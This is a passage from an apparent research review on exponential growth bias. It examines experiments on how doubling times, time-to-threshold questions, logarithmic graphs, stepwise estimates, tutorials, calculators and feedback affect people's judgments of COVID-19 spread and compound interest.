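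Finally, officials may have understood the growth and still hesitated. Closing schools and businesses does immediate, visible harm, while nobody sees the infections it prevents. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* notes that people in a liberal democracy are generally sceptical of such limits on their freedom, although it mainly argues that exponential growth bias makes them recognise the danger too late. The bias could thus delay measures indirectly, if politicians wait for public support. But Lammers and colleagues cite a poll in which only one in four Americans opposed social distancing in late March. Officials may also have had a status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. *Can We Do Better Next Time* suggests this bias as a reason why Italians kept shaking hands and eating out with friends.

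These causes can be hard to tell apart even with a record of what an official expected. Suppose 1,000 people have the virus today and the number doubles every three days, reaching 32,000 in 15 days.

| Reason for delay | Number the official expects in 15 days | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth bias | 6,000, by adding 1,000 every three days | Notes with the correct doubling time next to a forecast that is far too low |
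| Wrong doubling time (six days instead of three) | 5,700 | A correct calculation from the wrong doubling time, and action soon after scientists revise it |
| Data that are six days old | 8,000, by starting from 250 cases | A correct doubling time and calculation, but an outdated starting number |
| Reluctance to bear the costs | 32,000 | An accurate forecast in private, and discussion of costs or public opinion |

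The first three officials expect similar numbers, so a low forecast is not enough to diagnose the bias. Minutes and briefing papers would help if they recorded the starting number and the doubling time as well as the forecast. Researchers could also run an experiment in which officials read about an imaginary outbreak and decide when to act. All of them would see the current number of cases and the doubling time, and half would also see the correct forecast. Officials given the forecast should act earlier than the others if the bias causes delay, but the forecast should make little difference if officials are mainly worried about costs.

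At least some officials in the United States had more than their own intuition to rely on. McAndrew and Reich sent their results to decision makers at state and federal health agencies every week. In mid-March, the results showed a 66% chance of more than 100,000 American deaths in 2020. Exponential growth bias is a poor explanation for delay by anyone who read and believed that estimate. But officials also received more reassuring forecasts. A computer model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

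## Presenting growth differently: doubling times, time to a threshold, logarithmic graphs

A health ministry can describe the same epidemic as growing by 26% a day or as doubling every three days. It can present the benefit of its measures as the number of infections they will prevent in the next month, or as the extra time before the country reaches a million infections. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested whether such choices affect how well people judge growth. They ran the experiment online with 459 students at Swiss universities, in fields such as law, medicine and architecture, on 25 and 26 March 2020, when Switzerland had closed its schools and non-essential shops.

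### Four wordings of the same epidemic

In every version, 974 people in a country have an infectious disease, and the number grows by 26% a day. Measures such as hand-washing and social distancing would reduce the daily growth rate to 9%. The students estimated the outcome at each rate and the benefit of the measures.

Schonger and Sele randomly assigned each student to one of four wordings. Students saw either growth rates or the equivalent doubling times of three and eight days, and estimated either the number of cases after 30 days or the time until the country reached one million cases. They were told not to use calculators, and each earned 10 Swiss francs regardless of accuracy.

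The table gives the median answers. The percentages are the shares of students who erred in the direction of the bias by estimating too few cases, too many days until the million, or too small a benefit.

| | Fast growth | Slow growth | Benefit of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct number of cases** | about 1 million | about 13,000 | about 985,000 |
| Median with growth rates | 15,000 (90%) | 5,000 (65%) | 8,600 (94%) |
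| Median with doubling times | 256,000 (67%) | 15,000 (41%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| **Correct number of days** | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| Median with growth rates | 30 (42%) | 90 (54%) | 60 (44%) |
| Median with doubling times | 30 (21%) | 80 (28%) | 50 (36%) |

Without compounding, 974 cases that grow by 26% a day would become about 8,600 after 30 days. (The median estimate of the benefit is also 8,600, by coincidence.) Students who read growth rates gave a median of 15,000 cases, much closer to this straight-line answer than to the correct answer of about a million. In Stango and Zinman's formula, this corresponds to missing about 61% of the exponent. Students who read doubling times gave a median of 256,000, which corresponds to missing only about 20%, but is still just a quarter of the correct number.

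Doubling times make the arithmetic easier. Thirty days contain ten three-day periods, and many people can double a number ten times in their heads, but hardly anyone can multiply by 1.26 thirty times. The median of 256,000 equals 1,000 cases doubled eight times, so some students may have doubled correctly but stopped too early. "Doubles" also makes it clear that growth is multiplicative, while readers could take "grows by 26%" to mean adding 26% of the original number each day. The experiment can't separate these two advantages.

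Schonger and Sele (2021) suggest that people use the rule of 72 to convert growth rates into doubling times themselves. For 9% growth, the rule gives the correct eight days. For 26%, it gives 2.8 days instead of 3, and someone who then calculated correctly would expect about 1.8 million cases after 30 days. That is far too high, but a much smaller error than an estimate of 15,000. They also suggest that regulators consider making lenders disclose doubling times and final amounts, because an annual percentage rate is probably not enough. They tested neither proposal on borrowers.

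### Why the question about time was easier

Asking students how long the country would take to reach a million cases brought their median answer to the correct 30 days, even when they were given growth rates. A student who assumed linear growth would have added about 253 cases a day and answered 3,945 days, or nearly eleven years, so the typical student clearly did not reason that way. The typical student also reasoned differently from the students asked about case numbers. At the percentage rate that takes 974 cases to only 15,000 in 30 days, growing from 974 to a million would take 76 days.

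Schonger and Sele note that the question about time is a logarithmic problem. They cite anthropological evidence that people naturally use logarithmic scales, but add that this need not make logarithmic problems intuitive. Their experiment does not show why students did better, and there are simpler explanations. The question already contains the large number, so students don't have to produce one. With doubling times, they can count the ten doublings from roughly 1,000 to a million and multiply by three days. Mistakes also affect the answer less, since stopping one doubling early halves an estimate of cases but changes an estimate of time by only three days.

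A student who didn't know the answer might also have guessed a month. Guessing a month can't explain the answers about slow growth, where the medians were 80 and 90 days and the correct answer was 80. However, asking about time reduced bias less when growth was slow. Among students who read growth rates, it reduced the share of biased answers from 65% to 54%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

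### The benefit of slowing growth

The measures would prevent about 985,000 of the million infections. The median student who read growth rates expected less than a hundredth of that number, and the median student who read doubling times expected about a twelfth. More students underestimated the benefit than underestimated the fast growth.

Linearizing accounts for part of this. The measures reduce the growth rate by 65%, from 26% to 9%. They would prevent 65% of new infections if growth were linear, but with compounding they prevent almost 99%. A person who linearizes both forecasts expects about 8,600 cases without the measures and 3,600 with them, so the measures appear to prevent 5,000 cases. That is 0.5% of the correct benefit, whereas the same person's forecast without the measures is 0.9% of the correct number.

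The students' estimates of the benefit were also lower than their own forecasts implied. Someone who expects 15,000 cases without the measures and 5,000 with them should put the benefit at 10,000. Among students who answered the question about the benefit first, 66% of those who read growth rates and 76% of those who read doubling times gave a number below the difference between their two forecasts. When Schonger and Sele fitted a line to these answers, the estimated benefit was about 37% of that difference with growth rates and 14% with doubling times.

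Students who had already made both forecasts were more consistent, with 69% and 81%. It might therefore help for a ministry to publish the forecasts with and without its measures side by side, instead of only announcing lower growth.

Students estimated the benefit much more accurately when it was expressed as days gained. Their median estimates were 60 and 50, and the correct answer was 50. But the experiment did not test whether they would support the measures. The wording people understand best may not be the most persuasive, since 50 extra days may sound less impressive than 985,000 fewer infections.

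### Predicting from a logarithmic graph

A logarithmic axis is a natural remedy for the bias because it turns exponential growth into a straight line, and people extend straight lines well, as Ciccione and colleagues found with scatterplots. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) tested this remedy in April 2020 with 122 volunteers recruited through social media. The volunteers saw the first 20 days of an imaginary outbreak and estimated the number of cases on day 30. The five outbreaks in the study grew by 31% to 38% a day on average and reached between 2,000 and 10,000 cases.

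Each outbreak appeared on both a linear and a logarithmic axis, ending at either 1,000 or 10,000. The higher limit mimics a graph that also includes a country further into its epidemic, as when people in Britain compared their numbers with Italy's. A count of 500 cases reaches only 5% of the height of a linear axis ending at 10,000, so the growth up to that point looks almost flat. The same count reaches 67% of the height of a logarithmic axis from 1 to 10,000.

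The volunteers underestimated most when the linear axis ended at 10,000. On the logarithmic axis, the range made no difference, and their estimates for the slowest outbreak were close to correct. For the three fastest outbreaks, the logarithmic graphs had little or no advantage over a linear graph that ended at 1,000. Choosing a linear axis that fits the data therefore gives some of the improvement without logarithms.

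Hutzler and colleagues explained logarithmic scales to the volunteers beforehand, which newspapers rarely do at any length. Growth slowed during each outbreak, so the curves bent slightly even on the logarithmic axis. Anyone who continued them as straight lines would have guessed too high. The volunteers whose guesses were close must have noticed the bend, or missed it and made another error that offset the first.

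*Is my visualization better than yours* reports an experiment with 95 students in Lithuania, about half studying foreign languages and half computer science. They saw imaginary daily case numbers for Spain, the Czech Republic and Finland on either a linear or a logarithmic graph. Spain had a large outbreak, the Czech Republic had a similar one that started later, and Finland had a small one. The students then judged whether Czech cases were more likely to grow like Spain's or Finland's. The benchmark answer was Spain, which 96% of those with the logarithmic graph chose, compared with 60% of those with the linear graph.

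The students also predicted the number of new Czech cases on day 10, for which the benchmark answer was 640. With the linear graph, the average prediction was 282 among language students and 414 among computer science students. With the logarithmic graph, predictions were about 756 higher on average, or roughly 1,100. The logarithmic graph thus turned an underestimate by a factor of 1.8 into an overestimate by a factor of 1.7. The article argues that overestimates are often preferable in an epidemic, where recognising exponential growth matters more than the exact number, though this depends on how much harm a false alarm would do.

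### When logarithmic predictions were worse

Ryan and Evers found that logarithmic graphs made predictions less accurate (*Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*). Their participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, received no introduction to logarithms in the prediction experiments. The table shows how often participants guessed too low.

| What participants predicted | Participants | Too low with a linear axis | Too low with a logarithmic axis |
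|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in four real countries, up to ten days ahead | 266 | 78% | 77% |
| Cases in an imaginary country with known exponential growth, up to ten days ahead | 403 | 67% | 77% |
| Cases in four real countries, three days ahead | 265 | 76% | 61% |

The direction of the error is inconsistent. In the middle row, where the benchmark answer is least open to dispute, the logarithmic axis made underestimates more common, which is the opposite of what a remedy should do.

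Ryan and Evers base their conclusion about accuracy on the absolute error, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike. In the two experiments with forecasts up to ten days ahead, their planned tests found no difference between the axes. A difference appeared when they limited the influence of extreme answers and analysed all of a person's predictions together. Alone, this would be weak evidence, because trying several analyses makes a chance finding more likely. But in a later experiment with 891 people, predictions for all four countries were again less accurate with the logarithmic axis.

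One would expect larger errors when people read a logarithmic axis by eye. Suppose the distance from 10,000 to 100,000 is five centimetres. Someone who places a point half a centimetre too high overestimates by 26%, which is 2,600 cases near the bottom of that stretch and more than 20,000 near the top. On a linear axis, the same slip adds the same number of cases at any height.

The conflict with the results of Hutzler and colleagues may come from their introduction to logarithmic scales. The Lithuanian students made predictions before and after a short explanation of their graph, but *Is my visualization better than yours* analyses the change in predictions only for the linear graph. When Ryan and Evers asked 384 people to rank three countries by how soon their cases would double, the linear and logarithmic groups did equally well, even though a steeper line on a logarithmic graph means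 a shorter doubling time, which should have made the ranking easier. The Lithuanian students' success with the Czech curve may therefore not extend to every comparison.

A table of numbers may work better than either kind of graph. Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022), in *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?*, gave Americans the same five weeks of case counts as a table, a line graph or plain text. Across three experiments with 1,565 people in total, those shown tables made more accurate forecasts than those shown graphs, but were less confident. In the first experiment, Fansher and colleagues excluded 400 of the 1,198 people they recruited because they made impossible forecasts, such as a fall in the cumulative total. Many people apparently don't understand what such numbers count, and changing a graph's axis won't help with that.

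### Reading what has already happened

The case for linear graphs is strongest when people only need to describe past growth. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 Americans either a linear or a logarithmic graph of total US COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020. They asked whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. With the linear graph, 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% with the logarithmic graph. On a similar question about an imaginary infection, the figures were about 92% and 10%, judging from the reported statistics. Both groups were about equally confident.

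Such a low score suggests that the logarithmic graph misled people. If total deaths rise from 1,000 to 10,000 in one week and to 40,000 in the next, the first week adds 9,000 deaths and the second adds 30,000. But on a logarithmic axis the line climbs less in the second week, because a fourfold increase is smaller than a tenfold one. A person who reads the line's rise as the number of new deaths concludes that fewer people died in the second week.

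The Lithuanian students made similar mistakes.

| Question | Correct with a linear axis | Correct with a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| Between which days did Spain's daily cases increase more? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change? | 93% | 54% |

For the question about day 6, the point lay halfway between the lines for 100 and 1,000, which means about 300 on a logarithmic axis, but many students answered 500. Computer science students made this mistake twice as often as language students (62% against 31%), although the groups did not differ significantly overall.

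*Is my visualization better than yours* concludes that the choice of axis should depend on the task, with linear axes for describing data and logarithmic ones for predicting. This explains why researchers who asked different questions reached opposite conclusions, but it fits the results of the reading tasks better than those of the prediction tasks. Romano and colleagues also asked people to predict total deaths one week later. The average prediction was 63,429 with the linear graph and 71,250 with the logarithmic one, and the actual number was 54,256. By mid-April, deaths were growing by only about 5% a day, and both groups guessed too high. Exponential growth bias, which leads people to underestimate growth, was therefore not the main problem, so the logarithmic graph could not help by correcting it.

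The design of the graphs may also have mattered. A reader commenting on the blog post *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) objected that the linear axis had a label every 10,000 deaths, while the logarithmic one had none between 10,000 and 100,000. The reader also suspected that people would do better with logarithmic graphs when forecasting four weeks ahead or judging whether transmission had slowed. Romano and colleagues replied that they could not rule this out, and that they had taken the graphs from a popular website because people would see them there.

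A short explanation removes some of the difficulty, at least for people who know some mathematics. The Lithuanian students read two slides about their graph and then answered the same questions again. On the question about day 6, computer science students with the logarithmic graph improved from 35% to 89% correct, but language students improved only from 50% to 58%. The second set of graphs also had more labels and gridlines, so the slides may not explain all of the improvement.

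### Judging danger and choosing a policy

There is no benchmark for how dangerous an epidemic is, but Ryan and Evers found that logarithmic graphs made COVID-19 look milder. In their experiment with 265 people, the average rating of how fast cases would grow was 5.3 out of 7 with a linear axis and 4.5 with a logarithmic one. Ratings of danger differed less (5.85 and 5.67), as did support for strict measures (5.42 and 5.16). In their experiment with 891 people, those who saw logarithmic graphs also planned to do less to protect themselves.

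The gentler slope probably explains this. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* describes an experiment that used a fixed scale of risk, with no curve to look steep or flat. In that experiment, people trusted a linear scale slightly more, but the choice of scale did not change how large they thought the risk was.

A video of less than two minutes about logarithmic graphs reduced the graphs' effect on perceived growth and danger but did not remove it. In their preprint, *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, Ryan and Evers advise using such graphs for the public only when necessary. That makes sense if the aim is to convey the size of an outbreak. But if growth is slowing, someone who worries less after seeing a logarithmic curve flatten is not necessarily mistaken.

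The evidence that the axis changes people's views on policy is weaker. Romano and colleagues report that people who saw the linear graph wanted non-essential businesses to reopen later, but supported closing them less strongly. They also said they would wear masks less often, but were more willing to pay a tax to provide them. These four differences were detectable only after statistical adjustment. Without it, even the difference in worry was not significant at the 5% level.

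The adjustment is a problem because it controls for whether people understood the graph, which depended heavily on which graph they saw. It therefore compares the 41% who understood the logarithmic graph with the 84% who understood the linear one, and the first group may well be better at mathematics or more interested in the news. The unadjusted comparison is more trustworthy because people were randomly assigned to a graph.

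It also agrees with what Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) found in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*. In early April 2020, they asked 2,500 Canadians how strongly they supported the instruction to stay at home and when they expected nearly everyone to return to work. Some people first saw a linear graph of cases, some a logarithmic one and some no graph. The answers were practically the same in all three groups.

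Graphs may still affect support for policy in other circumstances. More than half of the Canadians gave the stay-at-home instruction the highest possible rating, which left little room for a graph to increase support. Sevi and colleagues add that people may already have formed firm opinions, or have seen so many graphs of both kinds that one more made no difference. A graph might have more influence early in an outbreak, when people know less. Ryan and Evers' participants rated several countries, including some whose epidemics they had probably not followed, which may explain why the axis affected their views on restrictions.

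### Results that recur and results from one sample

There is good evidence that people read past numbers better from linear graphs than from logarithmic ones, since this result appeared both in a large American sample and among Lithuanian students. Ryan and Evers repeatedly found that logarithmic graphs make people perceive less growth and danger, but all their participants came from Mechanical Turk. Results for predictions conflict, and logarithmic graphs helped most clearly when volunteers had just read an explanation.

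Doubling times and questions about time have the largest measured effect on exponential growth bias, but all of that evidence comes from one group of Swiss students, because both of Schonger and Sele's papers analyse the same experiment. Doubling times lowered the share of biased answers in all six comparisons, though the reduction was not significant for questions about the benefit of the measures. The experiment also used numbers that made the calculation easy. Ten doublings turn 974 into almost exactly a million, and at three days each they take exactly 30 days. Schonger and Sele did not test less tidy numbers, older people or savings accounts.

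None of the experiments tested what happens when people use the same presentation for months, as readers of a daily case graph do. Recommending logarithmic graphs in 1917, the economist Irving Fisher wrote, "When one is once accustomed to it, it never misleads." A single sitting can't test his claim about habit, but experience does not seem to prevent all misreading. *Is my visualization better than yours* cites research in which even professional ecologists interpreted graphs more accurately when the axes were linear. Showing linear and logarithmic graphs together might give readers the advantages of each. Romano and colleagues considered testing this but decided to put more people in the two groups they already had.

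## Step-by-step estimates, warnings, teaching and calculators

People can't choose how a bank or newspaper words a question about growth, so researchers have also tried to improve how people work out an answer. Lammers and colleagues tested two simple remedies on guesses about COVID-19 cases in the second half of March 2020.

### A three-sentence warning

In one experiment, Americans guessed the total number of US cases on each day from 17 to 23 March. A randomly chosen group first read a short warning that the virus spreads faster each day, that many people wrongly imagine a steady pace, and that the number of patients doubles every three days.

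People who read the warning made guesses that curved upwards more but still understated the growth. They also supported social distancing more than the others did. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.019), but Lammers and colleagues do not report how large it was, so the warning may have changed opinions only slightly.

The warning included the doubling time, three days, as well as a reminder about a common mistake. Someone who remembered a total of about 25,000 cases on 22 March could halve it to get 12,500 for 19 March, and halve it again to get 6,250 for 16 March. The other participants did not have the doubling time. The improvement may therefore have come from this information, and the reminder may have added little. Support for distancing could also have risen because the warning made the virus sound worse than people had thought.

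### Four guesses along the way

In a further experiment, Lammers and colleagues avoided this problem by telling all participants the current number of US cases and that it was doubling every three days. Everyone estimated the number 15 days later. One group answered directly, while the other first guessed the number for four dates in between, three days apart.

The group that made the four extra guesses gave final estimates that were 173% higher on average. They also supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly (p = 0.024). A statistical analysis suggested they did so because they expected more cases. That is plausible, but Lammers and colleagues randomly assigned only the extra guesses, not the expectations. Spending longer thinking about the epidemic might also have made people more worried.

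Working in steps had not helped Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants in 1975, who had to judge the growth factor themselves and used too small a factor at every step. The Americans knew that each step was a doubling, which may explain their success. Lammers and colleagues suggest instead that people were more receptive because the virus threatened them personally. They did not test the steps on a less alarming subject, so both explanations remain possible.

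*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* describes a replication with 124 political science students in Germany in November 2020. It also raises a concern about the American data, in which many participants gave implausibly high numbers at the first step. This suggests that 10 to 15% did not read the question properly or answered at random. A few such answers can distort an average. If nine people answer one million and a tenth answers 20 million, the average is 2.9 million. Careless participants were probably in both groups, so the steps may still have helped, but the 173% figure is not a reliable measure of how much.

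The German students read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed cases on 22 March 2020 and about 50,000 on 25 March. Without a calculator, they estimated how many there would be on 9 April. One group received no help, while the other read that the easiest method was to double the number every three days and had space to write down the four intermediate results. The average estimate was 142% higher in the group that received help.

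These students had recently finished school, and politicians had been warning them about exponential growth for months, yet without help they did about as badly as the Americans had. Hearing the term often had apparently not taught them what it implied. But the students who got help again received a hint that the control group lacked, this time the instruction to keep doubling.

The students who received help rated restrictions on social contacts about 0.8 points higher on a 10-point scale. Their approval of closing restaurants, compulsory masks and hybrid teaching was not significantly higher. Testing four measures gives four chances of a false positive, which weakens the evidence on contact restrictions. A common correction would require a p-value below 0.0125, and the two tests for contact restrictions gave 0.037 and 0.013.

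### Why a corrected guess can be too high

Cases that double every three days double five times in 15 days, a 32-fold increase. With 50,000 cases on 25 March, the benchmark answer for 9 April is therefore 1.6 million. The actual count was a little under half a million.

| Date in 2020 | Doubling every three days | Adding 25,000 every three days | Reported US cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 50,000 | 50,000 | about 50,000 |
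| 31 March | 200,000 | 100,000 | about 200,000 |
| 9 April | 1,600,000 | 175,000 | a little under 500,000 |

Cases kept doubling at the same rate until the end of March, but over the next nine days the doubling time lengthened to about a week. Extending a straight line from the two numbers in the German questionnaire would have given 175,000, which was too low by a factor of less than three. Doubling correctly five times would have given a forecast that was too high by a factor of more than three, so the straight line was slightly closer.

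Growth slowed because people changed their behaviour. By early April, schools and many businesses had closed, and people were avoiding one another. If the doubling had continued, the number of cases would have exceeded the American population in early May, so growth had to slow eventually. Limits on testing may also have held down the reported count.

The 1.6 million figure is still useful to someone deciding whether to support a lockdown, since it estimates what would happen if nobody acted. But Lammers and colleagues asked people to guess how the virus would spread, and did not tell them to assume unchanged behaviour. A participant who expected the restrictions to work would have had good reason to give a lower number. The steps were exactly one doubling time apart, which may have discouraged people from considering the effect of the restrictions.

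Their two experiments therefore show that a little help improves people's compounding, but not that it makes their forecasts more accurate. Working in steps could in principle also improve forecasts, if people checked at each step whether the doubling time had changed. Someone who assumed two more doublings at three days each, and then expected the doubling time to lengthen to a week, would have predicted about 490,000 cases.

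*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* recommends that politicians who speak of exponential growth also give the number of infections expected after one, two, three and four weeks. If 50,000 cases double every three days, those numbers are about 250,000, 1.3 million, 6.4 million and 32 million. The last would probably be far too high, because people would act on the first ones. A politician who published all four would need to say clearly that they assumed no change in behaviour, or risk losing the public's trust when infections fell short of them.

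### Teaching the formula

A lesson could be more useful than help with a single question if people remember it and apply it to new problems. In a 2017 study, Foltice and Langer taught German university students the formula for compound savings. According to Foltice's later summary, the students learned the formula quickly and made smaller errors on savings questions, even without a calculator. They also did better on questions about repaying loans. This is the clearest report of a lesson carrying over to a different type of problem.

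Foltice then tested the idea on his sample of 354 American adults. They estimated what $30,000 would become at a given interest rate, and what a $30,000 car would cost after years of inflation. They answered first without an online calculator and then with one. They then took a five-to-ten-minute tutorial, in which half learned the formula and half used a spreadsheet that showed how savings and prices grow. Afterward, they all answered four questions without help and four with a calculator or the spreadsheet.

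Foltice scored each answer on a scale where 0 is correct and 1 is the straight-line answer. Scores above 1 mean guesses below the straight line, and negative scores mean guesses that are too high. For $30,000 invested at 10% for 30 years, the correct answer is $523,482 and the straight-line answer, which uses simple interest, is $120,000. A score of 0.5 means an answer of about $241,000.

| 30-year questions | Before the tutorial | After the tutorial |
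|---|---|---|
| Savings, no calculator, median score | 0.83 at 5%, 0.97 at 10% | 0.66 for both rates together |
| Inflation, no calculator, median score | 1.00 at both rates | 0.00 for both rates together |
| Savings, with help, correct answers | 37.5% | 66.8% |
| Inflation, with help, correct answers | 29.5% | 61.6% |

The tutorial clearly helped people use a calculator, but its effect on intuition is harder to judge. A score of 0.66 on the 10% savings question means an answer of about $190,000, still far below the correct $523,482. The inflation questions have the same correct answers as the savings questions, yet the median score on the inflation questions was perfect. Average scores were slightly below zero for inflation and slightly above zero for savings, so some people must have guessed much too high after the tutorial. It may have persuaded people to give bigger numbers without improving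 their sense of how big the numbers should be.

The practice questions could have encouraged this. One showed that $30,000 grows to $352,112 in 32 years at 8%, and remembering that figure would have helped a few minutes later. The final questions also used the same rates and periods as earlier ones, so a participant could have found the answers with the spreadsheet during the tutorial.

Foltice did not include a group that answered all the questions twice without a tutorial, so he could not measure the effect of practice alone. He found no difference in bias between the two kinds of tutorial. With help available, the spreadsheet group gave slightly more correct answers (68.0%) than the formula group (60.5%), perhaps because the spreadsheet did the whole calculation.

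The largest gains were among the 188 people who at first answered no questions correctly with the calculator. With help, their median answer went from the straight-line one to the correct one for both savings and inflation. Luck can't explain why the typical member of this group could now do the calculation, although some improvement would be likely in any group chosen for its poor results, because a few people will have had an unlucky first attempt.

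Before the tutorial, people who could calculate correctly also made better guesses without a calculator. Their median score on savings was 0.30, compared with 1.00 for the others. Foltice sees this as further evidence that knowing how to calculate improves intuition, but it could equally mean that people who are good with numbers do better at both. Foltice also cites Foltice and Langer's study of American students as support for the link between calculation and intuition, while Schonger and Sele cite the same study as a case where teaching had almost no effect. Both could be right, since people who already know a formula may differ from people who have just learned it.

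### Training with graphs, and real pension contributions

In the Lithuanian experiment described in *Is my visualization better than yours*, the two explanatory slides improved the predictions of students who saw the linear graph. The share who correctly expected Czech cases to grow like Spain's rose from 61% to 93%. Predictions for day 10 moved closer to the benchmark of 640, rising from 414 to 615 among computer science students and from 282 to 406 among language students.

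Before the slides, only 42% of each group recognised from the logarithmic graph when Spain's daily cases increased more. Afterwards, 96% of the computer science students and 73% of the language students did. The groups had not differed significantly beforehand, so a mathematical education seems to have helped mainly by making the explanation easier to use.

The students saw the same data minutes later and were allowed to change their answers. Being asked again may itself have suggested that their first answers were wrong. *Is my visualization better than yours* acknowledges that the slides might have worked simply by making students look more carefully, and proposes comparing the slides with a plain instruction to look more carefully.

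In a field experiment in China, Changcheng Song found that a lesson on compound interest raised pension contributions. Schonger and Sele cite it as a case in which teaching partly reduced the bias. For pensions, even a lesson that is soon forgotten may be enough, because the money keeps compounding if a saver sets a higher contribution once and leaves it in place.

Nobody retested the participants in Foltice's tutorial, the Lithuanian training or Lammers and colleagues' experiments after a delay. Foltice names this as a limitation of his study. People gave better answers the same day, but the improvements may have faded within a week. Only the loan questions in Foltice and Langer's 2017 study tested whether people could apply a lesson to a different kind of problem.

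### Learning from feedback

People can also learn by finding out how wrong their earlier estimates were. In 1991, MacKinnon and Wearing studied feedback on forecasts of exponential change. Levy and Tasoff list their study among attempts to reduce the bias. Overall, those attempts had mixed results. According to Cordes and colleagues, MacKinnon and Wearing also found that people's ability to judge growth differs from their ability to judge a decline that levels off, so practice with one may not help with the other.

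Foltice reports a more recent study in which Banerjee and Majumdar told participants about their own exponential growth bias. This feedback improved the participants' decisions about risky investments and made their expectations for the economy more moderate, which suggests that feedback can influence decisions beyond the original forecast.

But feedback can also teach people a correction that works only for one kind of question. Suppose someone estimates how much 100 will grow at 7% per period over 20 periods by adding 7 each period. They answer 240, then learn that the correct value is 387. Next time, they might multiply their straight-line answer by 1.6. For 40 periods, that gives about 610, while the correct value is 1,497. To do better, they have to understand why their first answer was too low. Feedback is also slow for many decisions. A modeller who predicts next week's cases soon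 learns the result, but someone saving for retirement may have to wait 30 years.

### Doing the calculation for people

A pension provider can spare savers the calculation by telling them what their contributions will grow to. Goda, Manchester and Sojourner tested this in a field experiment, published in 2014, that gave savers projections of their retirement income. Contributions rose, which Schonger and Sele treat as evidence that misjudging growth affects real behaviour. Savers can use a projection without understanding compounding, and they don't have to remember anything for the next decision if the provider sends a new one.

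Savers who receive a projection by letter still need to trust the assumed return. If someone pays in $1,200 at the end of each year for 30 years, the fund reaches about $57,000 at 3%, $80,000 at 5% and $113,000 at 7%. A projection at 7% would remove the saver's arithmetic error but could leave them much too optimistic if returns were lower. Showing several rates would make the uncertainty visible but complicate the letter.

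People using a calculator still need to know the formula. Cordes and colleagues' business students already knew it, and calculators nearly eliminated their typical error on simple questions. Most of Foltice's participants didn't know the formula, and before the tutorial, 53% of all participants answered none of the four questions correctly, even with an on-screen scientific calculator. Calculators can also make answers worse. Cordes and colleagues cite Foltice and Langer's finding that some people trust a wrong formula and ignore their common sense.

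Levy and Tasoff tested a graph that people could use without a formula. After the American participants had answered ten questions, the researchers randomly chose 185 to see a graph below each later question, while 384 continued without one. The graph showed how $100 grows at the interest rates in the question, and participants could choose the number of periods. If the question was about $100 growing at 10% for 20 periods, they could practically read the answer, $673, off the graph.

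The graph had no effect on how well people judged growth. Participants worked online and could use calculators or ask friends throughout, so those who wanted help may already have had it. Others may have ignored the graph. Foltice gave people similar help with a spreadsheet, but in his tutorial he told them to open it, try different rates and solve a practice question. The contrast suggests that people may need to practise with a tool before they use it, though the two studies differed in too many ways to establish this.

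### Why people rarely ask for help

People who know they judge growth badly have a good reason to use a calculator or consult an adviser. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, Levy and Tasoff (2017) found that people overestimated their ability to answer questions about exponential growth, with or without a spreadsheet. Levy and Tasoff argue that this overconfidence is why the market has not solved the problem, since people who don't notice their errors won't pay anyone to correct them.

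Cordes and colleagues measured students' confidence and willingness to pay. After each estimate without a calculator, the students stated the probability that it was within 10% of the correct answer. The average was 37%, but only 8% of the estimates were that close. The students were overconfident, but on average they still saw a 63% chance of an error of more than 10%, which is a reason to seek help.

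The students then said how much they would pay to have their reward depend on the answer they would later give with a calculator. A computer drew a random price between €0 and €15. If the price was below the student's offer, the student paid that price and the calculator answer counted. Otherwise, the original answer counted. Under this rule, students do best by offering exactly what they expect to gain.

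On average, the students offered €8.52 for a benefit of €7.04, which was too much, contrary to what Cordes and colleagues had expected from overconfident people. The main problem was that offers rose by only 8 cents for every extra euro the calculator was worth. On questions about regular saving, the calculator increased the reward by just €1.62, but students offered €8.65. A student who bought it for €5 would have lost €3.38 on average.

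The amount students offered for help depended much more on how unsure they felt. A student with no confidence in an answer offered €5.57 more than one who was completely confident. Doubt made students want help, whether or not it was suitable. On regular saving, they thought they had a 59% chance of being nearly right with the calculator, but only 10% of their answers were.

These results seem to conflict with Levy and Tasoff's argument that overconfident people demand too little help. One possible reason is that Cordes and colleagues asked about confidence after every question, which made students consider that they might be wrong. Borrowers don't usually face that question when they sign a loan agreement. Cordes and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider reminding people, just before they make a financial decision, that their intuition about growth is unreliable. Their results imply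 that such a reminder would also have to point people to the right kind of help.

General awareness of the bias is not enough. Schonger and Sele's Swiss students estimated the fast-growing epidemic, then said whether they thought other participants' answers were too low, about right or too high.

| What students estimated | Expected others to show the bias | Showed it themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, given growth rates | 83% | 90% |
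| Cases, given doubling times | 91% | 67% |
| Days until a million cases, given growth rates | 66% | 42% |
| Days until a million cases, given doubling times | 66% | 21% |

In the first row, at least 73% of the students must have guessed too low themselves while expecting others to guess too low. In the second row, it was at least 58%. Some may have thought they were better than other people. Others may have adjusted their own answers upwards but by too little, since someone can know that people guess low without knowing by how much. Among students given growth rates, the median answer was 15,000, and the correct number was more than 60 times as large.

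The last two rows show that students did not know when to expect the bias. Two-thirds thought that others would overestimate the time until a million cases, but most students did not overestimate it. They seem to have learned that people underestimate exponential growth and applied this rule to every question, including those that most people answered without the bias.

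## Experiments and forecasting records on the pace of AI progress

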